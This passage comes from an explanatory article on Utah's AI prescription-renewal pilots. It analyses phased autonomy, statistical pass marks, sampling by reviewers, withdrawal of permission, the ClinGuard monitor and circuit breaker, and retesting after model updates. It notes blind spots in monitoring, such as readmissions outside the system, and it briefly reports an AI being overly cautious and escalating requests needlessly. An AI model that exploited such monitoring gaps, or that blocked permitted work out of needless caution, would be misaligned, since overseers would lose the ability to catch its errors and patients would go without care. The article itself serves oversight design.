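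This was a good answer for phase one, but it did not settle the doctors' main worry, which was whether the AI should later act without that review. The American College of Physicians raised the same objection in a letter to the board's chair and added that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

The board has a stronger case for a say in what happens next than for suspending the pilot. Stopping a pilot in which doctors approve everything would prevent little harm and end the collection of evidence. But the agreement promises to share the benchmark results with the board, and the board can do little with them if the state has already acted on them. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group, which could start by agreeing on the missing pass marks before anyone knows whether Doctronic would meet them.

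### Nolla and the other pilots

In October 2026, Utah announced three more health pilots, with Nolla Health, August AI and Expect Fitness. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review. The table shows how the agreements set the four factors. Its entries for the three newer agreements are based on the descriptions in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

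| Pilot | Patient | Task | Clinician's review | State rules relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Utah residents with an existing prescription | Renew listed drugs unchanged | Before, then after, then 5–10% | Licensing and telehealth |
| August AI | Stable adults | Renew non-controlled maintenance drugs unchanged | Before, then after | Pharmacy, nursing, medical, osteopathic and telehealth |
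| Nolla Health | People with mild to moderate acne | Start or renew acne treatments applied to the skin | Two doctors before, then all cases after, then at least 10% | Pharmacy, medical and osteopathic |
| Expect Fitness | Women with pelvic floor problems | Write home exercise plans | Physical therapists, in the initial phase | Telehealth, pharmacy, medical and physical therapy, among others |

Unlike Doctronic's AI, Nolla's may start a treatment. It scores acne from photographs of the face taken at five angles and picks a drug from a restricted list. Choosing a treatment takes more judgement than renewing one, but the possible harm from acne treatment is usually smaller, because a patient whose cream irritates her skin can stop using it. A wrongly renewed blood thinner could do far more damage.

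August AI's pilot resembles Doctronic's, and its software also screens patients for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness turns a questionnaire into diagnosis codes and the codes into an exercise plan. Exercises are among the most reversible treatments, but the software diagnoses patients without a physical exam, and the plan will be wrong if the diagnosis is.

Legion Health, a telepsychiatry company, already had its own agreement by April. Two large health systems, Intermountain and the University of Utah's, have also joined the state's programme, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

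Unlike Doctronic, Nolla has numerical pass marks. To move to the next phase, its AI must agree with the reviewing doctors in at least 95% of cases and must not miss any "hard stop", a reason why a patient can't have the drug and must see a doctor. This is a clear improvement, because both the company and the state will know if the AI fails.

### What the thresholds can show

The fewer patients a phase covers, the less informative its pass marks are. Suppose Nolla's first phase covered 100 patients. The table gives 95% limits, calculated in the same way as for an AI that makes no mistakes on a small group.

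| Result | What the true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| No serious event in 100 patients | Up to about 3% |
| No serious event in 250 patients | Up to about 1.2% |
| No serious event in 1,250 patients | Up to about 0.24% |
| Agreement in 95 of 100 cases | Between roughly 89% and 98% |

A 3% rate might be tolerable if the harm were a skin rash but would be alarming if it were internal bleeding. If a service with no serious events in 100 patients grew to 10,000, its record would not rule out 300 serious events. The 1,250 patients in Doctronic's first two phases would give much better evidence, though 1,000 of them will have received their prescriptions before a doctor reviewed them.

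Many results under the 95% pass mark also depend on chance. With 100 patients, an AI whose true agreement rate is 92% would pass about 18% of the time, and one whose true rate is 95% would fail about 38% of the time. A larger first phase would make both errors less likely.

Rare hard stops are also difficult to test. If only ten of the 100 patients had one, an AI that caught all ten could still miss about a quarter of hard stops in the long run. The state could ask the company to add invented patients with hard stops to the test. These would be less realistic than real patients, but the company could create hundreds of them.

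Once an AI reaches the last phase, the monthly sample has to find whatever the earlier phases missed. If the AI makes a particular mistake in one of every 200 prescriptions, the chance that a sample of $n$ includes at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{200}\right)^n$$

A sample of 30 prescriptions has about a 14% chance of including at least one mistake. If the reviewer notices only half the mistakes, the chance that she catches one falls to about 7%. Doctors would need to check about 600 prescriptions for a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, which would take 20 months at 30 a month.

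A fixed percentage therefore protects patients of a large service much better than those of a small one. Ten percent of 300 monthly prescriptions is 30, while 5% of 10,000 is 500, which gives a 92% chance of including the same mistake in the first month. The agreements should set a minimum number of checks alongside the percentage. Reviewers could also check every renewal of the riskiest drugs and fewer of the others, since a random sample will mostly contain antihistamines and heartburn tablets if those are what most patients take.

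### Agreement with doctors and benefit to patients

Even perfect agreement with doctors would not show that patients are better off. Where doctors approve 95% of requests, software that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time but miss the other 5%, which are the requests a check is meant to find. Nolla's condition on hard stops therefore matters more than its condition on agreement.

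The doctors may also agree with the AI because they have seen its answer, or because they have seen only the information it collected. In Doctronic's results, doctors judged whether a renewal was appropriate based on the patient history the AI had taken. If the AI never asked about a recent fall, neither it nor the doctor would know that the patient's blood pressure might now be too low, and they would agree to renew the drug that is making her dizzy. The American College of Physicians told the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe for independent use.

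When an AI and a clinician disagree, the AI's diagnosis can be the better one. In Doctronic's urgent-care study, experts reviewed the cases where the two diagnoses differed and preferred the AI's in 36.1% of them. A pass mark based on agreement would count all of those cases against the AI.

Evidence of benefit has to come from patient outcomes. Pavelle blames missed medication for 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and says about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting a prescription. If he is right, Doctronic's patients should spend fewer days without their medication than similar patients who ask a clinic for their prescriptions, and eventually have better blood pressure and fewer hospital stays. A trial could test this by randomly offering the service to half of the people who want it and comparing the two groups after six months.

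Utah's office acknowledges on its status page that it has no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it scheduled most outcome measures for the later phases. The new benchmarks for phase three are patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes, although the agreement also calls for an annual review of clinical outcomes. Putting safety first is sensible, but it means the state won't know how much patients gain in exchange for the extra risk when it decides whether to remove the doctor's approval. The state could measure missed days of medication now, since patients in phase one already use the service.

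### Taking permission back

The Utah office may end the Doctronic pilot by terminating the agreement at any time and for any reason, after which the company loses its protection. It can also require further safeguards or amend the safety plan in writing, so it could remove one drug or return the AI to phase one without closing the service.

The agreement does not specify what would make the office do this. It also relies heavily on the company to report problems. Doctronic must report any bad outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who goes to hospital with high potassium may not think to tell the chatbot that renewed her tablets. The state could look for such cases itself by comparing renewals with hospital records, if patients consented.

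A clinic could decide its responses in advance. For lisinopril renewals, they might look like this:

| What happens | What the AI may do next |
|---|---|
| It renews the drug for a patient whose record shows high potassium | Draft all renewals of this and similar drugs for a doctor's signature, starting at once |
| Doctors disagree with four of the month's 30 sampled renewals | Keep renewing, with a doctor checking every case the next day |
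| The link to the laboratory fails | Draft renewals until the link works again |
| The vendor replaces the language model | Draft renewals until the new version has passed its tests |

The threshold of four disagreements in the second row is a compromise between false alarms and missed declines. If doctors normally disagree with 5% of renewals, a sample of 30 will contain two or more disagreements in about 45% of months, and a clinic that reacted each time would soon stop taking the rule seriously. Four or more would occur by chance in only about 6% of months. If the disagreement rate tripled to 15%, the sample would reach four in about two-thirds of months, so the clinic would probably notice a real decline within a month or two.

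Removing permission should be quicker than restoring it, because a late pause can harm a patient, while an unnecessary one takes up some of doctors' time. One serious mistake is enough reason to pause, although it is weak evidence about the overall error rate. Restoring permission requires an explanation of the mistake and a new run of supervised cases.

### ClinGuard's automatic downgrade

Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose software that would make such changes automatically. ClinGuard supervises AI agents that coordinate care, for example by sending referrals or arranging a place in a nursing facility. Like the Clinical Harness, it checks each proposed action against fixed rules, and can approve it, send it back for revision, block it or escalate it.

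Under ClinGuard, the AI earns autonomy separately for each type of task, so a good record in sending referrals would not allow it to update medication lists. The confidence it needs to act also depends on the task, its risk and the hospital unit, with higher thresholds for irreversible actions. ClinGuard links each action to the exact versions of the policies and care pathway behind it, so a hospital that changed its discharge pathway in June could separate the results from before and after the change. High-risk clinical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them, whatever the AI's record.

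A monitor tracks delays, blocked unsafe actions, incidents, changes in performance over time and differences between patient groups. If these measures worsen, a "circuit breaker" lowers the AI's autonomy for that task. The monitor also tracks how often clinicians override the checks. If they do so too often, the hospital recalibrates the threshold in shadow mode, where it has no effect on care, and puts the new threshold into use only after clinicians have reviewed it.

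Automatic downgrading can restrict a tool sooner than a committee that meets once a month. A committee may also hesitate to restrict a popular tool, but a rule it agreed to beforehand would still apply. However, the circuit breaker can react only to what the monitor records. It would quickly detect that nursing facilities were rejecting referrals, because the rejections come back through the same system, but it might entirely miss a patient's readmission to a hospital across the state line.

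Nobody has yet shown that ClinGuard works in practice. Wu and colleagues ran it on a database of past hospital records and do not claim that it improves safety or reduces work. They propose a pilot at Duke University. Until there are results, the best reason to copy the design is that its principles are sensible, particularly granting autonomy by task and deciding in advance when to withdraw it.

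### What a model update should do to permission

Evidence about an AI applies to the version that produced it. After the first results, Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the requests on which it had been overly cautious. That would help patients whom the AI escalates unnecessarily. It would also make the AI less cautious than the version the doctors reviewed, and some of the newly approved requests would come from patients whom the old version was right to escalate.

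Doctronic's safety plan includes regular improvements to the AI, some of them made by training it on clinical outcomes, but the agreement does not require a phase to restart after a change. If the company released five versions during the first 250 patients, each would have been used with only about 50 of them. Even if none of those 50 had a serious event, the true rate for that version could still be nearly 6%.

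Starting over after every change would be excessive, though, and might lead companies to postpone useful repairs. The clinic or regulator could match the test to the change. New wording on a consent screen needs a quick check, and a corrected drug-interaction table needs a test of the affected drugs. With a new language model, the AI may ask different questions and misunderstand different answers, so it should lose its permission to act alone until someone has retested the whole task.

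That test need not take months. The company could run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past requests and have doctors review only the cases where the two versions' decisions differ. If 40 differed, two doctors could read them all in an afternoon. The comparison would miss mistakes that both versions make, and past requests can't show how patients respond to new questions. The new version should therefore also handle some live cases with a doctor's approval. ClinGuard similarly requires updates to pass repeated tests and a period in shadow mode.

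Pavelle hopes to add diabetes drugs and GLP-1s to the list once the system has proved safe and effective. Good results with tablets would be weak evidence of how the system would perform with insulin, because the right dose may change from week to week and a photograph of the label can't show whether the patient is injecting it correctly. The new drugs should therefore also start in phase one, even if the drugs already on the list have reached phase three.

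### Who does the returned work

When an AI loses permission, its work goes back to people. Suppose a service in phase three renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and doctors check 5% of them. At three minutes each, the checks take 25 hours a month. If the state returned the service to phase one, where doctors check every renewal, the checks would immediately take 500 hours a month, the work of three or four full-time doctors.

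Doctronic might manage, since it reports a network of more than 100 doctors in Utah, and each would need to spend about five hours. A rural clinic that adopted the software because its only doctor was overworked could not. That doctor would either approve the renewals without reading them or let them pile up while patients ran out of tablets.

A service could avoid this by giving the AI no more cases than its doctors could take back. If they could find 200 spare hours in a month, the limit would be 4,000 renewals. The limit would be unpopular with a company that wants to expand, and in some places it would keep patients from a service that works well. A higher limit is reasonable if the service can remove permission for one drug or one clinic at a time, because doctors would then have to take back only part of the work.

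Money also makes it harder to return to phase one. Doctronic launched with a fee of $4 per renewal, but a three-minute check by a doctor earning $150 an hour would cost $7.50. The company would lose money on every renewal that a doctor reviewed properly, so it would have good reason to leave phase one quickly and resist returning. The state shouldn't leave either decision to the company.

A week's supply would be a sensible stopgap when an AI's permission is downgraded, unless the fault involves the drug itself. But Doctronic's agreement allows no renewal shorter than 30 days.
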